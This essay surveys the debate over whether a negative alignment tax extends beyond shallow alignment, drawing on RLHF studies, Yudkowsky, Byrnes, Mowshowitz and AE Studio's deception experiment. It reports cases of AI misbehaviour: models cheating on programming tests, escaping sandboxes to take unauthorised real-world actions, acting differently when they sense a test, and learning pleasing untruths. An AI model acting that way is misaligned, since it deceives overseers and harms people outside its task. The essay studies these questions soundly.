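# The objection that a negative alignment tax applies only to shallow alignment

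## What is a negative alignment tax, and what do the critics dispute?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want of them. The *alignment tax* is the extra money, time or lost performance involved in building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The *Alignment Tax* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, describes two extremes. The best case is no tax, where an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes everything that made the system useful, so a developer has to choose between an unaligned system and none at all.

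A method has a *negative alignment tax* if it aligns a system and also makes it more capable, so that even a developer with no interest in safety would use it. Some researchers argue that such methods already exist. Critics reply that they exist only for *shallow alignment*, meaning good behaviour on tasks and in conditions that people can check today, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The critics are worried about *robust alignment*, which is good behaviour that holds when a system is more capable than its overseers, meets new situations or could gain by misbehaving. Their case draws on writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the field, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Several of these writers never use the phrase "negative alignment tax".

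### Where the term came from

Yudkowsky estimated the size of this tax in 2017, before it had that name. His page *Aligning adds time* compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and the same computing power. One hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut and ends with an unaligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to need at least 50% more time, or two more years, whichever is less. He reasoned from ordinary engineering, where most of the cost of a rocket goes into stopping it from exploding, and where NASA has paid about 100 times as much per line for code with almost no bugs. An aligned project would have to build monitoring tools, test for longer and reject quick solutions that its rival could use.

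Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry lists a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano as the first recorded use of the phrase, and notes that he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". EA Forum's *Alignment tax* page summarises his two ways of dealing with it. People can pay the tax, by persuading developers or helping them to coordinate, or they can reduce it, by favouring algorithms that are easier to align and improving the ones that are not.

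Yudkowsky measured the tax in extra years on a whole project. The evidence for a negative tax consists mostly of test scores and people's ratings of finished models, and much of the later disagreement comes from this change of unit.

### How RLHF works

Most of the argument concerns one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Before RLHF, developers train a language model on a vast amount of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer requests. When researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 in French to write a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments instead of a story.

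That example comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the base model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and people rank them. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings by giving each answer a score.
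3. The developers adjust the first model by trial and error so that its answers earn higher scores.

In its basic form, the last step maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

on average, where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *r* the score. The fraction compares the probability of that answer under the new model with its probability before the step began. The penalty, whose strength is β, discourages the model from drifting into odd text that happens to fool the reward model.

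The procedure trains the model to do more of whatever the raters reward, whether that is giving helpful answers or refusing requests, so nothing in it is specific to safety.

### AE Studio's argument

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, set out the optimistic view in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (September 2024). The company had surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals exclude each other. The survey is evidence only of opinion in the field. AE Studio's definition requires the system to be more capable "by virtue of its alignment properties", so a round of training that improved both alignment and capabilities side by side would not be enough.

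RLHF is the main example. AE Studio pointed out that RLHF makes the leading models' outputs less toxic and dangerous, and that the major laboratories adopted it because it also made the models better at tasks and conversation. Another example is process supervision, in which developers reward each step of a model's written reasoning rather than only the final answer. AE Studio credits this method for o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had just released, which did four times as well on a hard test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training). One reader objected that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its documentation that o1 was trained this way, which weakens the example.

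AE Studio was most enthusiastic about "prosocial" designs, though it had the least evidence for them. These designs would build something like empathy, or the ability to model other minds, into a system's own goals. A system that automatically took account of other people's interests might be better at social tasks and less inclined to harm anyone. In 2024 this was a hypothesis about architectures that nobody had yet built.

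The argument behind the examples is that investment in more powerful AI is so large that developers will keep building it whatever safety researchers advise. They would adopt a safety method out of self-interest if it improved performance, but would need goodwill to adopt one that reduced it. The ideal technique would remove the risk of human extinction and improve performance so much that no serious competitor could do without it.

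AE Studio conceded that nobody had a robust technique of this kind. It called RLHF "clearly not a perfect alignment technique" and said it probably would not scale to more powerful systems. A critic can therefore doubt that RLHF could align a superintelligence without disagreeing with AE Studio. They disagree about how much one can infer about future methods from a modest success with today's models.

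### The early evidence

The two studies that did most to establish the idea date from 2022 and concern models that are now very old. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, largely to prompts from OpenAI's customers. These raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The final RLHF run took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

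However, RLHF lowered scores on standard academic tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation, which Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original next-token training into the last training step. The corrected model beat GPT-3 on one commonsense test but trailed it on translation and two reading tests. InstructGPT therefore had a negative tax on the tasks customers asked for and a small positive tax on some academic tests.

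A month later the AI company Anthropic published a larger comparison, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It covered seven sizes of model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together. The small models lost performance across a wide range of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base versions when the prompt contained no worked examples, and equally well when it did. The small models may have been at an unfair disadvantage, because the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. The large models' gains were modest. In programming, a base model with a well-written prompt did slightly better than the one with RLHF, so some of the gain was available without alignment training.

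Bai and colleagues also found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. They had collected separate data for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better reply; for harmlessness, they tried to provoke it and marked the worse one. A reward model trained on only one of these datasets did worse than chance on the other. Some early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to any user who expressed displeasure, and the team had to add more helpfulness prompts to correct this. The conflict was weaker in larger models. Giving harmlessness ten times the weight of helpfulness reduced the smallest reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, and the largest model's by 1.5%.

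InstructGPT's gain did not come from harmlessness training because, as Bai and colleagues pointed out, the model had none. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The model would also follow harmful instructions. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

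The Anthropic results are harder to interpret because the main comparison is between base models and models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The right control is a model trained only for helpfulness, which Anthropic also built. *Constitutional AI* (2022), the company's paper on training a model with written principles, credits RLHF in the earlier work with improving instruction-following and describes the combined model as much more harmless than the helpful-only one. That fits the simplest reading of both studies, which is that helpfulness training improved performance and harmlessness training reduced it, though less so in larger models.

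AE Studio's side can fairly reply that helpfulness is part of what most researchers mean by alignment. Ouyang and colleagues counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty also improved along with usefulness. On tasks where the model had to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A critic can accept all this and still argue that a model's willingness to follow instructions was never the dangerous part of the problem.

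### Three meanings of "tax"

A comment on AE Studio's post distinguished three quantities that people call the alignment tax. All three concern effort, and two of them refer to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society.

- The *nearest-systems gap* is how much harder it is to build the closest safe transformative AI than the closest dangerous one.
- The *likely-systems gap* is how much harder a transformative AI is to build, on average, if it has to be safe than if it may be either safe or dangerous.
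- The *usefulness effect* is how much the average piece of alignment work takes away from the usefulness of AI.

The commenter argued that the usefulness effect can be negative while both gaps stay positive, and that optimism based on the usefulness effect alone was "way too hasty".

Suppose, for example, that a laboratory could build a dangerous transformative system in eight years and a safe one in eleven. It then adopts a feedback method that makes its models better at following instructions. The models sell well and speed up the laboratory's own research, so both systems would arrive two years sooner, in six and nine years. The tax is negative in the sense that alignment work has made AI more useful. But the nearest-systems gap is still three years, because the extra work on the safe system is on problems that the feedback method does not address. If three out of four likely systems are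 dangerous, the average system takes 6.75 years and the likely-systems gap is 2.25 years. A method would narrow the nearest-systems gap only if it shortened the safe path by more than the dangerous one.

In its reply, AE Studio accepted the distinction and said it was hoping for a narrower class of techniques, so good for both safety and capability that anyone who wanted the most capable AI would switch to them. In the example, the dangerous project could not adopt such a technique without becoming safer itself. The 2022 studies do not include such a technique. They measured the usefulness effect, whereas Yudkowsky's 50% is an estimate of something close to the nearest-systems gap, so the two do not contradict each other.

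### What "shallow" means, and the three objections

"Shallow" is a loose label, but it also has a narrower technical use. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. They gave 330 harmful requests to a base version of Meta's Llama 2, and it answered harmfully 68.6% of the time. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Conversely, a safety-trained model will often finish a harmful answer once an attacker has supplied the opening.

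Developers can reduce this defect. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), changing the order of the training examples made suppression of unsafe text about 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens. But a model could refuse from the first token to the last and still be shallowly aligned in the broader sense, because the test covers only requests that people already recognise as harmful.

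The critics raise three objections about alignment in that broader sense. First, methods that work while people can judge a model's answers may fail once they no longer can. For systems beyond that point, the standard for alignment in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* is a significant chance that anyone survives. Second, even a method with a negative tax may leave developers with settings that trade capability for safety, which the researcher Steven Byrnes calls safety-capabilities tradeoff dials. Third, customers pay for the helpfulness they can see, so competition may spread the methods that make models pleasant to use while doing little for safety that matters only in rare or future situations.

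## Would the methods that make today's models useful also align a superhuman one?

### Yudkowsky's generalisation argument

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that the methods that make today's models useful would not align a superhuman one. Developers train a model by letting it act, judging the results and adjusting it. They cannot do this with behaviour that would kill them, so they have to train the system while it is too weak to do irreparable harm. Whatever good behaviour it learns must then carry over to far more dangerous conditions. Yudkowsky expects this *distribution shift*, the difference between the situations in training and those the system meets later, to be very large.

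The argument so far needs two premises: that above some level of capability a single failure is irreversible, and that somebody will run a system above that level. Yudkowsky thinks somebody will, because one developer sticking to weak, safe systems would not stop a rival from building a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky then argues that some problems appear only at dangerous levels of capability. One example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers, which requires understanding them well. Another is a system with a real chance of replacing its operators, which a weak system never has. Researchers can imitate that situation with a weak model and train it to respond well, but he expects this to produce local patches that would break in a superintelligence. Few people would deny that new abilities bring new problems, but his argument needs the stronger premise that researchers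 will fail to foresee those problems and provoke them early. He accepts that foreseeing and provoking them would help, and says only that it "sounds possibly kinda hard".

Finally, he argues that capability generalises further than alignment. A false belief leads to failed predictions wherever a system acts on it, and those failures correct the belief. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that matches the trainers' wishes in every test but departs from them elsewhere. His one example of a process that produced general intelligence is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. Humans came to reason well enough to reach the Moon, but their goals drifted far enough from leaving descendants that they invented contraception.

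Yudkowsky's near-certainty that a superintelligence won't behave well depends on this last claim, the asymmetry between capability and alignment. Without it, he has shown only that nobody can test in advance whether a superintelligence will behave well, which is alarming but leaves open that it will.

### Are values easier to learn than skills?

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a reply to the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated their case, disputes the evolutionary example. Most people still want children, and many insist on having children genetically their own, so evolution's objective generalised better than the story about contraception implies. The essay also cites research in which models that learned to follow instructions in English question-answering also followed them in programming and in other languages. This is generalisation, but the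 new tasks were no more dangerous than the old ones.

Other optimists argue for the opposite asymmetry. Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining, their initial training on human writing. Later training only has to push them towards values they already represent, which on this view takes less work than teaching a skill. The low cost of InstructGPT's RLHF run fits this view. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer.

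But a system can predict human moral judgments accurately without acting on them. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* proposes that developers could soon use GPT-4's successors as an adequate "human value function", because these models can judge outcomes well and explain their judgments. It also concedes that this would not make an AI care about the result, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what a system cares about.

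Garriga-Alonso's evidence is that models have become better at following developers' intentions while developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning. The models' written reasoning is also mostly honest, and he knew of no case in which it contained a plan to take over the world. Readers were less impressed. One cited Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports that the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when the prompt asked it to report the problem instead.

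### Better at the margin

Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, reached a conclusion similar to Yudkowsky's without the analogy to evolution. OpenAI had said it looked for safety methods that improve as models become more intelligent. Mowshowitz agreed with the aim, but distinguished methods that improve with capability "on the margin, right now" from methods that keep working far beyond today's level. Many current techniques, he wrote, amount to having the AI figure out what people meant. A more intelligent model does that better, so his account explains why alignment and usefulness improve together at present.

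His example is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a version meant to reduce covert behaviour. Developers give the model the rules along with a task and collect its reasoning and actions. They then train it only on the examples in which it both behaved well and reasoned from the rules, for instance by noting that a principle forbids lying and then telling the truth.

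Suppose one of the rules forbids deceiving users. Intelligence helps a model follow it, because a better model will notice that a literally true answer can mislead, while a mediocre one may not. Now suppose a vastly more capable system has to run a large company under the same rules. It can consider plans that the people who wrote the rules never imagined, and the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find one that satisfies every rule in a way they would have rejected. Mowshowitz predicts that searching this hard would end in disaster even if the system is supposed to follow the spirit of the rules, but he offers no demonstration.

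Mowshowitz also doubts that layers of protection would catch the failure. If testing, monitoring and two other safeguards each missed a dangerous model one time in ten, independently, all four would miss it one time in 10,000. But the skills that get a model past one safeguard mostly get it past the others. If those skills overlapped completely, all four would fail one time in ten. He would count the four layers as perhaps one extra chance.

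Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects more continuity. His *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) says that "safety and alignment are AI capabilities" and that, like other capabilities, they improve as developers put in more resources. This comes close to a general theory of the negative tax, since improving a system's alignment would be one way of improving the system. But Barak denies that safety will be solved on its own, and notes that aviation needed 50 years to cut its fatality rate about a hundredfold. He also says his view assumes that future systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones.

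A year later, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak judged that more capable models were also more aligned on several measures, though the improvement was too slow given the higher stakes. He found it most encouraging that alignment had kept improving even though developers had arguably passed the point where people could supervise models reliably. This counts against any claim that alignment must stop improving once people can no longer check models reliably. The improvement has continued because models can monitor other models, which works only while they do not scheme or collude. Barak says that if they began to scheme, developers would find it hard even to measure alignment, a worry Mowshowitz shares.

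### Byrnes on imitation and ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes rejects the assumption that superintelligence will be a scaled-up version of today's models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) starts by asking how any AI could found companies or invent new sciences. Choosing actions at random would not work, so something must explain how the AI finds the actions that do. Byrnes thinks there are only two possible explanations in practice.

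- *Consequentialism*: the system has aims for the future and searches for actions that achieve them.
- *Imitative learning*: the system predicts what a skilled person would do, and does that.

Byrnes thinks consequentialist systems are ruthless by default, because programmers design them to maximise an objective by any means available. In such a system, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He argues that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people during pretraining, and that they are not ruthless because those people are not.

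That is why Byrnes gives the good behaviour of today's language models so little weight. If language models go on relying on imitation, he expects them never to get far beyond human knowledge, and some other kind of AI to become superintelligent instead. If someone does get a language model that far, he thinks they will do it by adding the full power of consequentialism. Either way, the source of the good behaviour would be gone. He does not think the problem is insoluble. Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain them, and he is trying to work out how programmers could do something similar for AI, though he says nobody knows how yet.

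Readers pressed Byrnes on the role of reinforcement learning, which makes up a growing share of language-model training. One suggested that a system built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as it became more consequentialist, since people pursue long-term aims and most are not ruthless. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box and have to build a civilisation's worth of new science. He thinks they would have to choose which ideas to keep based on what achieves results, and that over the centuries this would dilute whatever they had learned from human text.

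The forecast that language models will never get far beyond human knowledge dates from February 2026, and it becomes harder to defend with every new discovery they make. Byrnes could drop it and still reach his conclusion, which depends instead on the claim that heavy reinforcement learning wears away humane habits rather than building on them. He supports that claim with general reasoning and experience of older AI systems.

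In June Byrnes was more conciliatory. *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* repeats his pessimism about superintelligence, but says that more powerful language models, trained much as they are now, "might or might not" become severely misaligned. Current models are nice and obedient in some contexts and "mean, defiant, and just plain weird" in others. He therefore asked Yudkowsky and Soares to treat them as mixed evidence or as irrelevant, and to stop presenting them as proof that alignment is unsolved. He also criticized the optimists for not accounting for the effects of ever more reinforcement learning.

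### Does RLHF hide the failures that matter?

Another objection applies to existing models. RLHF trains a model on raters' judgments, so it can remove only the failures that raters recognise. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, which grew out of a comment on AE Studio's 2024 post, argues that the method "covers up misalignment" and so hides problems that researchers could otherwise have worked on.

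A model might give 100 harmful answers in a large test, of which raters can recognise 80. If RLHF eliminates 76 of those and none of the others, the raters see harmful answers fall from 80 to 4, a 95% improvement, while the true number falls from 100 to 24. The raters can't recognise 20 of the 24 that remain.

Training could also add to the hidden failures. Yudkowsky pointed out that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a model that learned their verdicts perfectly would learn the errors too. This already happens on a small scale. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that studies have found that models learn to give untrue answers that people prefer.

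AE Studio agreed with most of this, but replied that without such methods a leading model might tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. That is a good reason to use RLHF, but it doesn't make raters' preferences good evidence of robust alignment, because raters would miss the same failures after training that they missed during it.

### Could each generation align the next?

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes many short steps in place of the single leap Yudkowsky pictures from safe training to dangerous use. Developers would first train AI agents on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months, while people could still check that the agents followed instructions. Those agents would build a successor that people could trust with 24-month tasks, and the process would repeat, so no generation would have to align a system much more intelligent than itself.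 To oversee a stronger successor, large numbers of the weaker agents could grade its answers. They could also test it on problems with known answers, such as forecasts of past events.

A lot depends on whether errors accumulate. Ten doublings would take the agents from one-year tasks to thousand-year tasks. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving alignment, all ten would succeed about 90% of the time, but at 95% the figure falls to about 60%. The essay expresses the hope that partly aligned agents will build successors more aligned than they are. Mowshowitz fears that developers can at best copy their understanding from one system to the next, and that each copy will be slightly worse.

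Yudkowsky and Soares had already replied in their book, which the essay quotes, that an AI able to solve alignment would have to surpass human geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. The essay answers that the chain needs only an agent that reliably follows instructions on one-year research tasks. A reader objected that this assumes much of the solution, since Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks and alignment research is harder to check than code.

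People who work on such methods are hopeful but do not claim to have tested them on superhuman models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that basic techniques for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the field was still working "on easy mode".

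### AE Studio's self-other overlap experiment

AE Studio has responded by looking for deeper methods. Its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, distinguished techniques that developers can use for either alignment or capability from techniques that inherently improve both. He suspected that the company's prosocial designs would improve both.

The company tested a related idea. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took their inspiration from research linking human empathy to an overlap between the brain's representations of oneself and of others. They ran a language model on a prompt about itself, in which it wants to steal an object and must suggest a room to itself, and then on the same prompt about a burglar called Bob. They adjusted the model to reduce

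$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{self}} - a_i^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

where the *a* terms are the model's internal activity at one layer for each prompt. A smaller *L* means that the model processes the two cases more alike.

In the test, the model's goal is to have an expensive object for itself, and Bob asks which room the object is in. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The team trained each of three models five times and tested every version on 250 examples. They also measured general ability with MT-Bench, a test scored out of ten.

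| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

The drop in deception is impressive, because simply asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. But Carauleanu and colleagues' method did not have a negative tax. The smallest model's gain on MT-Bench was within the variation between training runs, and the two larger models, where the method worked best, lost about 5% of their scores, which is a small positive tax.

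The results also varied on new stories. In one about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, while the smallest still deceived him more than 99% of the time. In its summary of the work, AE Studio says it does not claim that the findings extend to all forms of deception or to real-world use. None of these models was capable enough to test what Yudkowsky or Byrnes predicts.

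### The evidence from 2026

Newer models provide more evidence for both sides. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessors at finding software vulnerabilities and, in controlled tests, less prone to escape from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

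Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions outside its test environment that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a British government evaluation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a comparable failure at OpenAI in July 2026, when several of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

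The more capable model escaped less often, as one would expect on Barak's view, which suggests that developers can reduce a serious fault after seeing it. This improvement does not amount to a negative tax, because nothing in these reports indicates that the training that made Mythos 5.2 safer also made it better at finding vulnerabilities. It also does not answer Yudkowsky's argument, which is about failures that leave nobody able to correct them.

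Evaluation awareness also casts some doubt on what the sandbox tests measure. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 more aware of its situation than the company's other recent models, and that Anthropic acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested affects the company's confidence in the model's safety. In one audit of the models' internal activity, reviewers found signs in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts that the model took the situation for a test and let that influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The 43% comes from different tests, so one cannot use it to correct the sandbox result. Anthropic could learn more by repeating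 the sandbox tests with the model's internal signs of suspicion suppressed and seeing whether it escapes more often.

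## Can a method with a negative tax still leave a trade-off between safety and capability?

Even if the methods that align today's models carry over to far more capable ones, developers would still have to decide how much safety work to do, and work that improves capability at first may stop doing so long before the system is safe enough. This objection is based on Steven Byrnes's 2021 argument that safety-capabilities tradeoff dials are inevitable in AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work).

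### Byrnes's dials

Byrnes gave four examples of these dials, where more safety means less capability:

- *Testing before deployment.* Testing catches some dangerous faults, but it takes staff, money and computing power away from training the next system.
- *Humans in the loop.* A system gets more done if it can carry out plans that nobody has checked, or that nobody can understand.
- *Access to resources.* Unfiltered internet access, money and extra computers let a system do more, but they also make it more likely that a failure of alignment becomes irreversible.
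- *Norms and laws.* A system that keeps cautiously to law and custom is less likely to do harm, but it will pass up some actions that would have worked very well.

Most of these choices concern how people run a system, whereas AE Studio's main examples, RLHF and process supervision, are ways to train one. A laboratory could therefore train a model by a method with a negative tax and still have to set all four dials. Byrnes was not answering AE Studio, which made its case three years after he wrote.

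A response on the Alignment Forum pointed out that four examples do not prove that dials are inevitable, then tried to repair the argument by asking what a proposal without a dial would look like. Safety researchers would have to agree that further checks were pointless. They might think so because the system was too deceptive for any check to catch, but then they would want nobody to release it, which is a larger trade-off. Or they might be completely certain that the system was safe, which the response considered wildly improbable. The repaired argument is persuasive as long as people remain uncertain about the systems they build.

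Byrnes expected some developers to choose the less safe setting because they were ambitious, overoptimistic or desperate, perhaps with a child dying of cancer or a company about to fail. Liability insurance could in principle make developers pay for the risks they impose, but after the worst accidents nobody would be left to sue. Expensive insurance might also drive research abroad or underground.

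He did not treat a dial as fatal to a proposal. He would reject a proposal outright only if the answer to both of these questions was yes:

1. Could an unsafe AI devise and carry out plans that the safe AI could not, even with extra time, money and computing power?
2. If so, would the safe AI be too limited even to do superhuman research on AI safety?

The second question matters because a limited system that could do such research might help people build a better one. If a proposal passes, Byrnes wants its dial to have the lowest possible alignment tax. He hopes a low tax, together with developers' own wish to keep control of their systems, will persuade many of them to choose the safe setting. He leaves a blank in his list for whatever law or coordination mechanism governance researchers can devise to counter the remaining pressure to choose a less safe setting.

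### The first units of safety and the last

Byrnes accepted that some testing makes a system more capable, because it helps the team understand what it has built. The trade-off begins once testing passes the amount that is best for capability. An invented example makes the difference clear. Let *h* be the units of testing a developer does, and let the system's capability be

$$C(h) = 100 + 8h - h^2$$

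With no testing, capability is 100. It peaks at 116 with four units of testing, so a developer with no interest in safety would do that much anyway. The fifth unit lowers capability by 1 point, the sixth by 3, the seventh by 5 and the eighth by 7, which brings it back to 100. If safety requires nine units, capability is 91, which is 9 points below a system with no testing and 25 below a rival that stops at the peak.

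Someone who measured only the first four units would correctly report a negative tax. The average tax over eight units would be zero, since capability ends where it began. Neither figure includes the ninth unit, which lowers capability by 9 points and which the system needs to be safe in this example. The objection would not apply if four units were enough for safety, but a negative tax on those units is not evidence that they are enough.

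### Can a better method shift the whole curve?

According to a comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a technique that helps capability can still contain an adjustable trade-off between safety and capability. An AI agent can work better if it predicts the results of an action before taking it. Predicting the ethical consequences as well as the cost and the chance of success takes slightly longer, so that part of the check has a small positive tax. AE Studio conceded that it may be too simple to call a whole technique negative-tax when a small change in how developers implement it could produce misaligned behaviour.

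AE Studio can reply that a good method improves the choices available at every setting. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* cites a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, in which averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better balance between alignment and the model's original abilities than more complex techniques did.

How much this helps depends on how the curve moves. Suppose a new method adds 30 points of capability at every level of testing in the invented example. A developer who does nine units now reaches 121, which is above the old peak of 116. But a rival can adopt the method too, stop at four units and reach 146, so the safe developer is still 25 points behind. A method that made five units of testing as informative as nine would do much more for safety. The safe developer could then stop at five units and reach 115 on the original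 curve, one point below the peak, and would have little reason to test less.

### Holtman on enforcement

Koen Holtman, who commented on Byrnes's essay, agreed that dials are inevitable but disagreed that the main aim should be to reduce how much capability a safe setting sacrifices. He argued that people trying to prevent a race to the bottom need dials that they can force every developer to set safely, which requires being able to detect violations. He regarded the capability that developers lose by complying as secondary. In the invented example, the loss of 25 points would give no developer an advantage if every developer had to do nine units and inspectors could count them.

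Byrnes added a line to his essay saying that it would help if outsiders could audit the settings. He still thought the size of the tax mattered, because with the same level of enforcement, more people will accept a tax of 0.1% than one of 80%. He also expected AGI research to be unusually hard to police, since people could do it in a hidden basement or a secret military base. Holtman granted that enforcement is hardly ever perfect and concluded that he and Byrnes did not fundamentally disagree.

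His point applies better to some dials than to others. An inspector could plausibly check how long a laboratory tested a model or whether the model had internet access. Checking how cautiously the model interprets the law would be much harder, so for a dial like that, a low alignment tax may matter more than a rule.

### The tax may peak later

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in a 2024 essay that what he called the safety tax, meaning how much people have to invest in safety to remain safe, may also change as AI becomes more capable. He expects the tax for avoiding an existential catastrophe to be low for early AGI, because systems about as intelligent as people would find it hard to build an independent power base or a leading laboratory. A system that tried to steer an existing laboratory from within would have to hide this from people who were looking for it.

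He expects the tax to be highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. These could do enormous damage, and they might arrive when AI had automated capabilities research but not safety research. Capabilities research may be easier to automate early because people can measure its success better. He thinks that by the time strong superintelligence arrived, earlier systems would probably have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment, and the tax would have fallen again.

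Cotton-Barratt said he was not very confident in this picture. The later fall is the more doubtful part, because it relies on AI systems doing trustworthy safety research during the most dangerous period, and Yudkowsky denies that anyone could trust them to do it. But the early part alone weakens the case for optimism. If the tax is low until systems become dangerous, we would see a low or negative tax on today's models whether or not the later peak was high. Cotton-Barratt advised starting to build the political support that would let people accept a high tax when they needed to.

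### Reasoning lost to safety training

Training also has adjustable settings, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained three open models, each with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. They used two sets of examples. DirectRefusal paired harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain had long reasoning before the answer. The table gives each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that it answered harmfully.

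| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal cut s1.1-32B's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the underlying model scored before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average only to 56.3%, but it also improved safety less. LIMO32B lost 8 points on GPQA without becoming any safer.

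These are large positive taxes, but they partly reflect a crude procedure. Huang and colleagues did safety training in a separate last stage, without mixing in reasoning problems, and they limited their conclusion to training in that order. Later work has removed much of the capability loss.

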